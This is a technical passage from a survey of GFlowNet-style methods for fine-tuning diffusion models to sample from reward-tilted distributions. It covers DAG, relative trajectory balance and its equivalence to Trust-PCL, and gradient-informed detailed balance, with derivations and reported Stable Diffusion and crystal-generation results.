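F(x_t, t)·p_θ(x_{t+Δt} | x_t) = F(x_{t+Δt}, t+Δt)·q(x_t | x_{t+Δt}).

The exact flow follows from applying the noising process to finished pictures weighted by their reward:

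F(x, t) = ∫ R(x₁)·q(x_t = x | x₁) dx₁

The flow is the reward function blurred by noise. At t = 0 the noise has erased all information about the image, so the flow is Z times the standard normal density. The fixed starting noise therefore doesn't prevent the model from reaching the target.

### DAG-DB and the forward-looking trick

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving GFlowNets for Text-to-Image Diffusion Alignment*, turned this condition into a training method for Stable Diffusion, which they named Diffusion Alignment with GFlowNets (DAG). Its first variant, DAG-DB, minimises the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides:

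ℓ_DB = [log F_φ(x_t, t) + log p_θ(x_{t+Δt} | x_t) − log F_φ(x_{t+Δt}, t+Δt) − log q(x_t | x_{t+Δt})]²

A second network, with weights φ, estimates the flow. It resembles the first half of Stable Diffusion's network, takes the noisy image, time and prompt as input, and outputs a single number. At t = 1 the reward replaces its output. Training adjusts both networks together.

In this form, the reward enters only at the last step, and its influence has to spread backwards through the flow estimates over 50 steps. Pan, Malkin and colleagues (2023) had proposed a remedy in *Better Training of GFlowNets with Local Credit and Incomplete Trajectories* for objects that can be scored before they are finished. For example, if the log-reward of a set is a sum over its elements, part of that sum is already known when the set is half-built. Their forward-looking trick factors this known part out of the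 flow, so the network has to learn only the rest.

A noisy image has no such partial score, because reward models are unreliable on noise. Zhang and colleagues therefore score the one-step prediction:

F_φ(x_t, t) = F̃_φ(x_t, t)·R(x̂₁(x_t, t)), with F̃_φ = 1 at t = 1.

The flow estimate thus starts from the reward of the predicted image, and the network F̃ learns a correction. On Aesthetic Score, DAG-DB did not learn effectively when this reward term was removed or computed directly on the noisy image.

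It also gives each step its own learning signal. With the new flow, the quantity inside the square is

log p_θ(x_{t+Δt} | x_t) − log q(x_t | x_{t+Δt}) − Δlog R(x̂₁) − Δlog F̃_φ,

where Δ is the change over the step. Suppose log R of the one-step prediction rises by 3 at one step and falls by 1 at the next. The loss pushes up the probability of the first step and pushes down that of the second, whereas DDPO gives both the same advantage, based on the finished picture. The signal is weakest early on, where one-step predictions are least reliable and training depends on the learned correction.

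No gradient passes through the reward, so it can remain a black box. But the method has to evaluate the reward on a prediction at every step, about 50 times per picture, while DDPO evaluates it once. The extra evaluations take little time if the reward is a small neural network, but a lot if it is a slow simulator. Memory limits the loss to one step at a time. Zhang and colleagues could fit only eight steps on each 80 GB GPU, and a loss spanning two steps would have halved the number of examples. GFlowNet losses over whole paths would need far more memory or fewer steps per picture.

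### DAG-KL

The second variant, DAG-KL, treats the same condition as a policy-gradient problem. Dividing detailed balance by F(x_t, t) gives the distribution that the denoising step should have:

g(x_{t+Δt}) = F(x_{t+Δt}, t+Δt)·q(x_t | x_{t+Δt})/F(x_t, t)

DAG-KL minimises KL(p_θ ‖ g) at each step. Let b = log(p_θ/g), treated as a constant when differentiating. The derivative of the KL divergence has two parts, E[b·∇_θ log p_θ] and E[∇_θ log p_θ]. The second is the derivative of a total probability, which is always one, so it vanishes. This leaves

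∇_θ KL(p_θ ‖ g) = E[b·∇_θ log p_θ(x_{t+Δt} | x_t)].

This is the REINFORCE estimator with the final reward replaced by −b, which is calculated separately for each step. The gradient of ℓ_DB with respect to θ is 2b·∇_θ log p_θ, so the two variants move the model in the same direction on average if the current model generated the samples.

The squared loss is zero exactly when balance holds, whichever model produced the samples. The KL gradient is correct only for samples from the current model, so DAG-KL corrects for out-of-date samples by multiplying b by DDPO's ratio ρ, clipped to the same narrow range. DAG-KL still trains the flow network on the squared loss.

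### When balance holds only approximately

In practice the loss never reaches zero. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, worked out what a small loss guarantees. Let L be half the average squared log-ratio between the two sides of detailed balance, p the model's distribution and π = R/Z the target. Then

KL(p ‖ π) + KL(π ‖ p) ≤ c·√(2·C·L).

The factor c measures how differently the model's own paths and paths run backwards from target samples use the steps of the graph. For 50-step generation, c is at most 100. The factor C is large when the training samples rarely include the steps on which the two sets of paths differ.

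The proof covers discrete graphs, so it is only a guide for images, but a large C is a real risk there because DAG trains on images from a recent version of its own model. If that model has stopped producing some kind of image, the loss can be small on everything it still produces, even though the target gives the missing kind substantial weight. In that case C is very large, and the bound guarantees almost nothing about how closely the model matches the target.

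### The Stable Diffusion experiments

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with LoRA on eight GPUs, using 100 rounds of 512 generated images each. They used three learned rewards and two based on file size, one favoring small files and the other large ones. They compared DAG with DDPO at the same number of generated images. On Aesthetic Score, both DAG variants ended at 7.66, while DDPO reached 6.32 and DPOK 6.19.

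For the diversity comparison, they took DDPO's last checkpoint and the earliest DAG checkpoint with a higher reward. Each cell gives reward, then diversity.

| Reward | DDPO | DAG-DB | DAG-KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small file size | −44.74 / 27.32 | −37.23 / 38.94 | −34.67 / 41.30 |
| Large file size | 197.83 / 25.72 | 294.68 / 35.25 | 218.93 / 27.68 |
| Aesthetic Score | 6.33 / 13.59 | 6.63 / 14.09 | 6.50 / 13.63 |
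| ImageReward | 0.29 / 26.04 | 0.51 / 44.91 | 0.48 / 30.37 |
| HPSv2 | 0.29 / 19.49 | 0.30 / 17.95 | 0.30 / 21.85 |

DAG has higher diversity in nine of the ten comparisons, though the margin on Aesthetic Score is negligible. The diversity measure is the FID between two batches of 2,048 images from the same model, with larger values counted as more diverse. This is an odd choice, because the distance would shrink to zero for any model as the batches grew, however varied its images. It captures sampling error, which grows with the spread of the images but measures that spread only indirectly.

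DDPO may also have been a weak baseline. It reached an Aesthetic Score of 6.32 after 51,200 images, far below the 7.4 that Clark and colleagues reported for DDPO after a similar number. The set-ups differ, but much of DAG's lead could come from how DDPO was tuned.

A small experiment on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images in ten classes, isolates the difference in objectives. The reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed a car, truck, ship or plane. Both methods raised this probability to almost 1, but DDPO produced one particular plane repeatedly, while DAG produced different kinds of vehicle. Repeating one plane is enough to earn a high reward, but sampling in proportion to reward requires a mixture of vehicles.

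Later results are less favourable to DAG on diversity. In the 2024 paper on gradient-informed GFlowNets, Liu and colleagues trained the same base model for 200 updates and measured diversity with DreamSim. On Aesthetic Score, DAG-DB raised the reward from 5.83 to 7.73, but diversity fell by more than half, from 0.359 to 0.159. DDPO kept a diversity of 0.330 but reached a reward of only 6.68. Because the two methods ended at different rewards, these results don't show which is better at equal reward.

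### A target without the base model

The main limitation of DAG is that its target, R(x)/Z, leaves out the base model. In the example with two types of picture, the type with reward 2 has a probability of 0.881 under this target at λ = 1, compared with 0.451 under the tilted distribution. The difference is much more serious for bad pictures that happen to score well. If we add a third type, a noise pattern with reward 3 that the base model makes once in a million pictures, its probability is 0.705 when sampling by reward alone and about 0.000012 under the tilted distribution.

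The temperature makes this worse. Zhang and colleagues set R(x) = exp(100·r(x)), or λ = 0.01. A picture that scores 0.1 higher on Aesthetic Score then has a target density e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as high, so the target is close to plain reward maximisation. The same setting has a much milder effect on HPSv2, where scores differ by hundredths. A penalty keeps each update close to the previous model, but no term in the loss involves the base model. The pictures stay natural mainly because training starts from the base model and stops well before reaching the target. With the reward for large files, however, the pictures did fill with high-frequency noise.

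The retest on HPSv2 fits this account. DAG-DB and DDPO reached the same reward there, 0.252, but DAG-DB moved further from the base model, with an FID of 866 against 681, where the base model's own value is 563. (The diversity printed for DDPO in this test, 0.035 against 0.325 for DAG-DB, is hard to reconcile with its lower FID and may be a misprint.)

In principle the correction is simple, and Zhang and colleagues mention it themselves: replace the noising term q in the loss with the base model's denoising step. The base model already satisfies detailed balance, with the density p_t of its noisy states as the flow. The flow for the tilted target is p_t·exp(V), where V is the value. Dividing one condition by the other removes q and p_t:

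exp(V(x_t, t))·p_θ(x_{t+Δt} | x_t) = exp(V(x_{t+Δt}, t+Δt))·p_base(x_{t+Δt} | x_t)

This is the optimal reweighting of the base model's steps that follows from the soft Bellman equation. The flow network now has to learn only the value, and the reward of the one-step prediction is a natural first guess for that value.

Liu and colleagues tested this version, which they call residual DB, again without reward gradients. On Aesthetic Score it reached 7.20 with a diversity of 0.194, but its average FID was 1,065, even further from the base model than DAG-DB's 595. FID varied widely across the three training runs, with a standard deviation of 587. Although the loss has the right target, training was evidently too unstable to reach it.

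## Relative trajectory balance and its equivalence to reinforcement learning

Relative trajectory balance (RTB) also uses a squared loss to train the model to sample from the tilted distribution, but it applies one equation to a complete denoising path instead of one to each step. It therefore needs no network to estimate flows or values at noisy states. Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2024) derived RTB from GFlowNets in *Amortizing intractable inference in diffusion models for vision, language, and control* and presented it as more accurate than reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2025) then proved in *Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL* that the RTB loss equals the loss of Trust-PCL, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, up to a constant factor.

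### One equation for a whole path

In detailed balance for the tilted target, the fine-tuned probability of a step times exp(V) before it equals the base model's probability times exp(V) after it. Multiply these equations along a path from noise to finished picture. Every intermediate value appears once on each side and cancels. At the end of the path, exp(V) is exp(r/λ). At the start it is Z, provided the starting noise has no influence on the finished picture. This leaves

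Z·p_θ(path) = p_base(path)·exp(r(x₁)/λ).

The residual Δ is the logarithm of the left side minus that of the right:

Δ = log Z + Σ_t log p_θ(x_{t+Δt} | x_t) − Σ_t log p_base(x_{t+Δt} | x_t) − r(x₁)/λ

RTB minimises Δ² by adjusting the network weights θ together with log Z, a single number for each prompt. Both models take normally distributed steps with the same standard deviation s_t, so each step contributes (|x_{t+Δt} − μ_base|² − |x_{t+Δt} − μ_θ|²)/(2s_t²) to the difference between their summed log-probabilities. Computing this term takes one evaluation of each network. RTB uses only the reward's value, so the reward function can be a black box.

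If the residual is zero on every path, then p_θ(path) = p_base(path)·exp(r(x₁)/λ)/Z. Many paths end in the same picture x, and all of them carry the same factor exp(r(x)/λ)/Z. Adding up their probabilities gives

p_θ(x) = p_base(x)·exp(r(x)/λ)/Z,

which is the tilted distribution. Because probabilities sum to one, the learned Z must then be the true normalising constant.

Because the factor is shared, the reward changes how likely a picture is, but not the relative probabilities of the paths that lead to it. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) makes the same point about language models that generate text by denoising. Its method, TraFL, uses the same idea but replaces the exact path probabilities with an approximation for the whole text.

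Relative trajectory balance has the same condition on the starting noise as DPOK. Adding up the path equation over all paths from one starting noise x₀ gives Z = E_base[exp(r/λ) | x₀], so this expectation must be the same for every x₀. If it varies because some starting noises lead to better pictures than others, no θ can make every residual zero.

In the example with two types of picture, treat each type as a single path and set λ = 1. Then Z = 1.639 and log Z = 0.494. At the base model the two log-probabilities cancel, so type B, with reward 2, has residual 0.494 − 2 = −1.506, and type A, with reward 0, has residual 0.494. The gradient of Δ² is 2Δ·∇_θ log p_θ(path), so training makes B more likely and A less likely. When B reaches probability 0.451, its log-ratio log(0.451/0.1) is 1.506 and its residual is zero. A's residual is then also zero, because log(0.549/0.9) = −0.494. If B overshot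 to 0.9, its residual would be 0.691 and training would lower its probability, whereas reward maximisation would keep raising it.

### Learning from paths the model did not generate

RTB allows off-policy training, the reinforcement learning term for training on paths that need not come from the current model. The RTB equation has to hold on every path, including those the current model would rarely take, so any path is a valid training example and its squared residual needs no correction for where it came from. A policy gradient is an average over the current model's own samples (on-policy training), so older samples need a correction such as DDPO's ratio ρ. RTB training also treats the path as fixed, so it does not backpropagate through the sampling.

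Venkatraman and colleagues took additional paths from a replay buffer, which stores earlier samples, and from good finished pictures. Adding noise to a finished picture step by step and reading the sequence backwards gives a denoising path that ends in that picture.

Such paths matter most when high rewards are rare. Suppose the example had a third type, with base probability one in a million and reward 15. Its weight in the target would be 10⁻⁶·e¹⁵ ≈ 3.27, so it should make up two thirds of the tilted distribution. But there is a 95% chance that 50,000 samples from the base model would include none of it, and on-policy training would then have no examples of it to learn from. With a single example in the buffer, training could start raising its probability.

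Yun, Om and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Posterior Inference with Diffusion Models for High-dimensional Black-box Optimization*. Their method uses RTB to fine-tune a diffusion model that proposes candidates in a search for high-scoring inputs to a function that takes a lot of resources to evaluate. Half of the training batches came from the current model, and half were noised paths from a buffer weighted towards high scores. On-policy training alone did clearly worse on both tasks, a 200-dimensional test function and a 102-parameter controller for a simulated running robot. *Data-to-Energy Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) likewise reports that on-policy training is insufficient for complex, high-dimensional targets, and uses a buffer 80% of the time in most of its experiments.

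Training too heavily on old samples can still worsen results. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025) applied the same residual to language models. Some processors generated answers continuously while another trained on a shared buffer, which made training at least four times faster. On a summarisation task, the win rate was 0.67 when training used the most recent answers for 40% of the queries, 0.82 for 50% and 0.80 for 60%. The equation is valid for any path, but a network with limited training learns more from paths close to those it currently generates.

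Bartoldson and colleagues also avoided learning Z. For a group of answers to the same prompt, they set log Z to the average of r/λ − log(p_θ/p_base), a variant known as VarGrad. For samples from the current model, this average estimates log Z − KL(p_θ ‖ p*), where both distributions are over whole paths, so it is too low until the model matches p*. In the two-type example, it starts at 0.2, while the true log Z is 0.494.

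RTB's main weakness is that a path of 50 steps has only one residual, so every step gets the same signal, as in DDPO. Venkatraman and colleagues list the resulting high gradient variance as a limitation, along with slow training and heavy memory use. For Stable Diffusion, they kept gradients for only 8 of the 50 steps. This is possible because the residual multiplies a sum of separate step gradients, so one can compute the residual without storing anything for backpropagation and then differentiate only a few steps.

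### The case against KL-regularised reinforcement learning

Venkatraman and colleagues illustrated the advantage of RTB on a two-dimensional problem. The base diffusion model produced an equally weighted mixture of 25 Gaussians, and the target kept nine of them with new weights. RTB reproduced the target closely, but REINFORCE with a KL penalty appeared to miss some of the nine, even after they tuned the penalty's weight. They concluded that "RL methods with KL regularization yield inaccurate inference".

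In larger experiments, they fine-tuned generators of handwritten digits and small CIFAR-10 images to produce a chosen class, with a classifier providing the reward. If r/λ is the log-probability of the class given the image, the tilted distribution is the base model's distribution conditional on that class, by Bayes' rule. They also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on ImageReward. In both settings they compared RTB with DDPO and DPOK, though the Stable Diffusion results come from a single training run per prompt. Other experiments covered filling gaps in text and learning control from recorded data.

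The claim about KL penalties is surprising because the tilted distribution exactly maximises the average reward minus λ times the KL divergence over paths. If REINFORCE did not reach that distribution, either the optimisation failed or REINFORCE was optimising a different objective.

### The proof that RTB is Trust-PCL

Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Trust-PCL*, had developed their algorithm for simulated robots. An agent maximises its total reward minus λ times its KL divergence from a reference policy. They showed that the best policy and its values satisfy an equation along any path, and they trained both by minimising the squared error in it. For a complete path, with no discounting of later rewards, the error is

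C = −V_soft(s₀) + Σ_t [r_t + λ log p_base(step t) − λ log p_θ(step t)],

where V_soft(s₀) is the learned value of the initial state. When the rewards along the path add up to r(x₁), setting V_soft(s₀) = λ log Z gives

C = −λ·(log Z + Σ_t log p_θ − Σ_t log p_base − r(x₁)/λ) = −λΔ.

Hence C² = λ²Δ². The two losses differ only by the constant factor λ², which has the same effect as changing the learning rate. Deleu and colleagues gave this proof and call it immediate once the symbols are matched. Nachum and colleagues had already written down the tilted distribution over paths and its constant Z, but they used them to choose λ.

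The original Trust-PCL was broader than this special case. It used shorter stretches of path, with learned values at both ends, and could add a bonus for random behaviour. Its reference policy was a slowly updated copy of the agent, whereas RTB uses a base model that never changes. A moving reference limits the size of each update but does not keep the agent close to its initial policy. The loss already existed, so RTB's contributions were the frozen base model and the application to denoising.

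Its off-policy use was not new either, since Trust-PCL had already trained from a replay buffer that favoured recent samples. On six control tasks, it matched or beat TRPO, a leading on-policy method of the time. Nachum and colleagues also ran Trust-PCL nearly on-policy, and it reached good rewards but needed far more experience.

### What went wrong in the 25-Gaussian test

Deleu and colleagues traced the failure of REINFORCE to its reward. The baseline had been trained on the positive GFlowNet reward R instead of r = log R, so its optimum was proportional to p_base·exp(R/λ) rather than the intended p_base·R.

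In the two-type example, type A has R = 1 and type B has R = e² ≈ 7.39. With λ = 1, the mistaken target weights A by 0.9·e ≈ 2.45 and B by 0.1·exp(7.39) ≈ 162. Type B then has probability 0.985 instead of 0.451, so even a perfect optimiser would appear to have lost a mode. The mistake can also give weight to samples that the correct target excludes, because where R is zero the weight becomes exp(0) = 1.

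Deleu and colleagues repeated the test with the correct reward and two further changes. They trained REINFORCE on the same exploratory samples as RTB, weighted to correct for the samples not coming from the model being trained, and they moved the KL penalty into the reward so that the baseline also accounts for it. The λ in this penalty is the temperature of the target, so it isn't tuned separately. Judging by plots of the samples, the corrected REINFORCE recovered the target as accurately as RTB.

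The experiment changed three things at once, so it does not show whether correcting the reward would have been enough without the exploratory samples. The corrected algorithm is also very close to RTB. It subtracts the batch average from r − λ log(p_θ/p_base), which gives exactly −λ times the VarGrad residual. Without the sample weights, its update would match that of VarGrad RTB up to a constant. The experiment therefore refutes the claim that KL-regularised reinforcement learning is inherently inaccurate, but it provides little evidence about how a plainer policy gradient would perform.

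### On-policy training and what is left to RTB

Deleu and colleagues also showed that RTB on the model's own samples has the same average gradient as REINFORCE with a KL penalty. With the path held fixed, the gradient of ½Δ² is

Δ·∇_θ log p_θ(path) = −(1/λ)·[r(x₁) − λ log(p_θ(path)/p_base(path)) − λ log Z]·∇_θ log p_θ(path).

The bracket contains the reward, the KL penalty for this path and a constant baseline (control variate) λ log Z. REINFORCE normally uses the batch average as its baseline, whereas RTB learns one and carries it over from batch to batch, but this difference affects only the noise in the gradient estimate.

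According to Deleu and colleagues, RTB trained on-policy in the original image experiments. Any advantage over a correctly specified REINFORCE with the same KL penalty could therefore come only from lower noise or better tuning, not from a better objective. They add that the baselines in the released code were plain REINFORCE, without the clipping that DDPO and DPOK normally use. DDPO does have a different objective from RTB because it lacks a KL penalty, but any method with the penalty would differ from DDPO in the same way.

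RTB's remaining advantage is that it is convenient to train off-policy. Its squared loss can use paths from a buffer or from noised images without importance weights, which become unreliable when the old and new models differ greatly. The gradient noise also disappears at the solution, because each path gives a zero gradient once every residual is zero. DPOK lacks this property because it multiplies the step gradients by the full reward and differentiates the KL penalty separately, so the two cancel only on average. Deleu and colleagues expect RTB and Trust-PCL to offer clearer benefits on harder tasks, but their paper does not test this. *Solving Bayesian inverse problems with diffusion priors and off-policy RL* (2025), which Yoshua Bengio, Berseth and Malkin from the original RTB paper co-wrote, describes RTB as an "off-policy reinforcement learning (RL) objective".

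### DPOK and RTB on the same crystal generator

Nazarov, Nakhodnov and colleagues (2026), in *DAMi*, compared RTB with DPOK on MiAD, a diffusion model that generates crystal structures. Each denoising step changes the shape of the repeating cell and the positions and elements of its atoms, and the path probability combines all three. The reward is −tanh((E − 0.1)/0.2), where E is the crystal's energy in electronvolts per atom above the convex hull (the lowest energy available to competing materials). CHGNet, a neural network trained on materials data, estimates E.

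They measured the percentage of generated crystals that are stable, unique within the sample and absent from a reference dataset. This percentage falls as the sample grows if the model repeats itself. They trained both methods at five temperatures, chose each checkpoint by its result on 2,000 crystals, and evaluated it on three sample sizes.

| λ | 2,000 crystals, DPOK | 2,000 crystals, RTB | 10,000 crystals, DPOK | 10,000 crystals, RTB | 100,000 crystals, DPOK | 100,000 crystals, RTB |
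|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 20.40 | 19.55 | 9.80 | 10.47 | 2.61 | 2.71 |
| 0.01 | 21.50 | 20.35 | 11.47 | 10.08 | 3.19 | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 17.25 | 21.80 | 15.15 | 15.69 | 9.73 | 7.81 |
| 0.5 | 13.90 | 17.15 | 12.24 | 15.55 | 9.92 | 10.32 |
| 2.5 | 13.65 | 14.80 | 11.42 | 13.47 | 9.87 | 10.31 |

The base model scored 12.65, 11.08 and 9.36. With λ = 0.01, both methods looked excellent on 2,000 crystals, but when generating 100,000 they found only about a third as many useful ones as the base model. The results depended far more on the temperature than on the method.

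RTB has the highest rate at each sample size, but its margins over the best DPOK result are only 0.30, 0.54 and 0.40 percentage points. With 2,000 crystals, a rate near 20% has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so that difference could easily be due to chance. With 100,000, the standard error is only about 0.1 points, but each rate comes from a single checkpoint, and another training run could change the order.

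Comparing the methods at equal λ can also mislead, even though they then share the same ideal target. DPOK at λ = 0.1 and RTB at λ = 0.5 gave nearly the same three rates, so at the checkpoints Nazarov and colleagues selected, DPOK evidently stayed closer to the base model than RTB did at the same λ. They used these two settings for their final comparison with Chemeleon2-GRPO, another fine-tuned crystal generator, which scored higher than both on 2,000 crystals (19.05) but lower than both on 100,000 (7.70).

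Another limitation of the study is that CHGNet supplies both the reward and the test of stability. If fine-tuning exploited errors in CHGNet's energy estimates, the measured rates would rise without any real improvement in the crystals.

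## Residual gradient-informed detailed balance

DAG, residual DB and relative trajectory balance use only the reward's values, so each denoising step or path provides a single number to learn from. Direct backpropagation gets far more information from the reward's derivative, but it doesn't target a defined distribution. Liu and colleagues (2024) combined the two approaches by differentiating the detailed balance condition. Their method, ∇-GFlowNet (∇, or "nabla", denotes a gradient), trains the model to follow the value gradient while targeting the tilted distribution.

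### Differentiating detailed balance

Write x for the noisy image before a denoising step and x′ for the cleaner one after it. In logarithms, detailed balance is

log F(x) + log p_θ(x′ | x) = log F(x′) + log q(x | x′),

where each flow is evaluated at its state's time. The equation must hold for every pair of states, so its derivatives with respect to x and x′ must match too. Differentiating with respect to the later state x′ removes F(x) and gives the forward ∇-DB condition:

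∇_x′ log p_θ(x′ | x) = ∇_x′ log q(x | x′) + ∇ log F(x′)

Differentiating with respect to the earlier state x removes F(x′) and gives the reverse ∇-DB condition:

∇_x log p_θ(x′ | x) = ∇_x log q(x | x′) − ∇ log F(x)

For a finished image, ∇ log F is the reward's gradient divided by λ. Training minimises the squared difference between the two sides of each condition.

Both sides are now arrays the size of the noisy image, so for Stable Diffusion 1.5 a single step gives 16,384 equations instead of one. The network that estimates ∇ log F must also output an array of this size, so Liu and colleagues used a scaled-down copy of Stable Diffusion's whole denoising network, not just its first half as in DAG.

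DAG-KL minimises the KL divergence between each denoising step and the distribution that detailed balance prescribes for it. The forward loss, averaged over samples from the current model, is proportional to the Fisher divergence between the same two distributions. The Fisher divergence compares the gradients of the log-densities, so it does not depend on their normalising constants.

### Subtracting the base model

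Like DAG, these conditions aim at a distribution that depends only on the reward. The remedy is the one that turned detailed balance into residual DB. Subtracting the base model's conditions from those of the fine-tuned model cancels the noising term q and replaces the log-flow with the value V, which leaves the residual ∇-DB conditions:

∇_x′ log p_θ(x′ | x) − ∇_x′ log p_base(x′ | x) = ∇V(x′)

∇_x log p_θ(x′ | x) − ∇_x log p_base(x′ | x) = −∇V(x)

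The forward condition becomes very simple when both models take normally distributed steps with the same standard deviation s_t. The derivative of log p_θ(x′ | x) with respect to x′ is −(x′ − μ_θ)/s_t², and the x′ terms cancel in the subtraction:

(μ_θ(x) − μ_base(x))/s_t² = ∇V(x′)

The fine-tuned model should therefore shift the mean of each step by s_t² times the value gradient. As the steps shrink, this becomes the exact correction to the base model's score. With finite steps it is an approximation, because the left side is fixed once x is known, while the value gradient can vary with the next state x′. The squared loss then fits the average value gradient over the next states in the training data.

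The normal example illustrates both conditions. The base model produces N(0, 1), r(x) = x and λ = 1. Stable Diffusion 1.5 mixes picture and noise with weights a_t and b_t, where a_t² + b_t² = 1. The signal fraction a_t² is the share of the noisy state's variance that comes from the picture. With these weights, the base model's noisy states also follow N(0, 1), and the exact value gradient is a_t at every state. In a step from signal fraction 0.25 to 0.36, a_t rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and the base model's step from state x has mean 5x/6 and variance 11/36. The forward condition shifts this mean by 11/36 · 0.6 ≈ 0.183. Noisy samples from the tilted distribution N(1, 1) have mean 0.5 before the step and 5/6 · 0.5 + 0.183 = 0.6 after it, which is the correct mean at a_t = 0.6.

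The reverse condition determines the earlier state's value gradient from the later state's. With the same shift, the derivative of log p_θ − log p_base with respect to x is −5/6 · 0.6 = −0.5, so the value gradient at the earlier state must be 0.5. Repeating this at each step carries the reward's gradient from the finished image back to the noise.

### Why the theory needs both directions

If both conditions hold for every pair of states, the model samples from the tilted distribution. To see this, integrate each condition. The forward condition gives

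p_θ(x′ | x)/p_base(x′ | x) = exp(V(x′))/c(x)

for some unknown function c of the earlier state, because differentiation with respect to x′ discards anything that depends only on x. The reverse condition gives the same ratio as d(x′)/exp(V(x)), with an unknown function d of the later state. Equating the two expressions and rearranging gives

exp(V(x′))/d(x′) = c(x)/exp(V(x)).

The left side depends only on x′ and the right side only on x, so both must be constant. Hence c(x) is proportional to exp(V(x)), and the forward condition becomes residual DB. Multiplying over a whole path gives relative trajectory balance, and therefore the tilted distribution. This again requires that the starting noise have no influence on the final image. Liu and colleagues drop the value of the starting noise in their proof without stating this requirement.

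The forward condition alone guarantees much less, because it ties each denoising step to the value gradient at the next state but doesn't tie the value gradients at different times to each other. Suppose the network outputs zero at every noisy state and the correct reward gradient only for finished pictures. A model that copies the base model until the last step, then makes the required shift, has zero forward loss. In the normal example, if the last step has variance 0.01, this model produces samples with mean 0.01 instead of 1.

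Combining the forward and reverse conditions also removes the need for the value network. Each intermediate state appears in the forward condition of the step before it and the reverse condition of the step after it. Both conditions contain the value gradient at that state, so adding them cancels it. Liu and colleagues compare the result to two forces on the intermediate image that must balance. They did not train this way because the reward's influence would have to pass back through every later step of a long path to reach the early ones.

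They also consider imperfect base models, whose denoising steps do not exactly reverse the noising process. They describe residual ∇-DB as biased in this case and propose a second learned term to compensate. But deriving the tilted distribution from the residual conditions does not use the noising process. If those conditions hold, the target is still the distribution that the base model produces, reweighted by exp(r/λ). An imperfect base model matters mainly because its images may depend slightly on the starting noise.

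### An attenuated guess and a learned correction

Learning the value gradient from nothing would be slow. Liu and colleagues start from the gradient of the reward of the one-step prediction, as in the forward-looking trick, and train a network g_φ to correct it:

∇V(x, t) ≈ γ_t·∇_x r(x̂₁(x, t))/λ + g_φ(x, t)

Computing the guess requires backpropagating from the reward model through the image decoder and a single evaluation of the denoising network, but not through the chain of denoising steps as in full backpropagation. The attenuation factor γ_t equals the signal fraction, so it is close to 0 in the early, noisy stages and reaches 1 for the finished image. A further loss term pushes g_φ towards zero for finished images, where the reward gradient is exact.

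At signal fraction 0.25 in the normal example, the one-step prediction is 0.5x and its reward has gradient 0.5, which equals the true value gradient. Attenuation reduces this to 0.25 · 0.5 = 0.125, so the network has to learn a correction of 0.375 that it would not need without attenuation. If the correction stayed at zero and the steps were very small, the model would end at N(0.5, 1), the tilted distribution for twice the temperature, instead of N(1, 1).

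With a curved reward, the attenuated guess can instead be the more accurate one. For example, if the reward is r(x) = −2x², which favours samples near zero, and λ is still 1, the one-step prediction has reward −0.5x², with gradient −x. Averaging exp(r) over the clean images that could have produced the noisy state gives a true value gradient of −0.25x. The unattenuated guess is therefore four times too large, while the attenuated guess is exactly right. The attenuated guess is exact only at this signal fraction, so no fixed schedule removes the need for a correction.

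Liu and colleagues chose the schedule on the looser argument that the flow's slope should usually be smaller at noisier states, because noise blurs the flow. When they removed the attenuation, the reward rose faster but diversity and prior preservation got worse, as one would expect if the unattenuated guess is often too strong for real reward models.

### Making the training stable and affordable

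Tiny changes in an image can change its reward abruptly, which makes the reward's gradients unreliable. Liu and colleagues smooth the gradients by adding a little noise to three copies of the one-step prediction, decoding each copy, and averaging the resulting gradients.

The loss also includes a penalty on the squared difference between the noise estimates of the current model and the model before the last update. The penalty's weight is 2,000 for Aesthetic Score and 5,000 for the other rewards. As in DAG, the penalty limits the size of each update but does not tie the model to the base model.

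Computing reward gradients at all 50 steps would take a long time, so the method trains on 10% of the steps of each path, one from each of five equal intervals, always including the last step. Using 20% or 30% made little difference to the reward and seemed to increase diversity slightly. This suggests that each step already provides a fairly precise learning signal, as expected when each step gives one equation for every component of the image.

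Each round generates 64 images and makes two updates. The images come from a slightly older version of the model, but, as with relative trajectory balance, the loss needs no importance weights. The losses contain derivatives, so training on them can introduce second-order gradients. Including these gradients worsened the trade-off between the reward and the two measures of preservation.

The official code release, *Nabla-GFlowNet* (lzzcd001), recommends running the reward model and its gradients in 32-bit precision, because a common 16-bit format can cause large numerical errors. It also suggests shortening the optimiser's memory of past gradient sizes, which makes training more stable and may remove the need for a strong penalty on each update. An optional setting saves memory by using only the forward loss and omitting the correction network, but according to the notes this reduces diversity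 and prior preservation. In the normal example, omitting the correction makes the model too cautious, so this warning is another sign that real rewards behave more like the curved example.

### Results on Stable Diffusion 1.5

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with LoRA for 200 updates and repeated each experiment with three random seeds. For Aesthetic Score they used 45 simple prompts naming animals, and for HPSv2 they used prompts for photographs and paintings. The baselines were the zeroth-order methods DDPO, DAG-DB and residual DB, and the first-order methods ReFL and DRaFT. For each method they evaluated the model with the highest mean reward.

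| Method | Aesthetic Score | Diversity | FID | HPSv2 | Diversity | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.83 | 0.359 | 216 | 0.238 | 0.378 | 563 |
| DDPO | 6.68 | 0.330 | 312 | 0.252 | 0.035 (probably a misprint) | 681 |
| DAG-DB | 7.73 | 0.159 | 595 | 0.252 | 0.325 | 866 |
| Residual DB | 7.20 | 0.194 | 1,065 | 0.255 | 0.325 | 840 |
| ReFL | 9.53 | 0.082 | 1,765 | 0.367 | 0.198 | 1,191 |
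| DRaFT-1 | 10.16 | 0.042 | 1,665 | 0.370 | 0.190 | 1,222 |
| DRaFT-LV | 10.21 | 0.064 | 1,854 | 0.375 | 0.211 | 1,164 |
| ∇-GFlowNet, both losses | 7.90 | 0.297 | 317 | 0.353 | 0.244 | 1,000 |
| ∇-GFlowNet, forward loss only | 7.86 | 0.292 | 318 | 0.353 | 0.244 | 973 |

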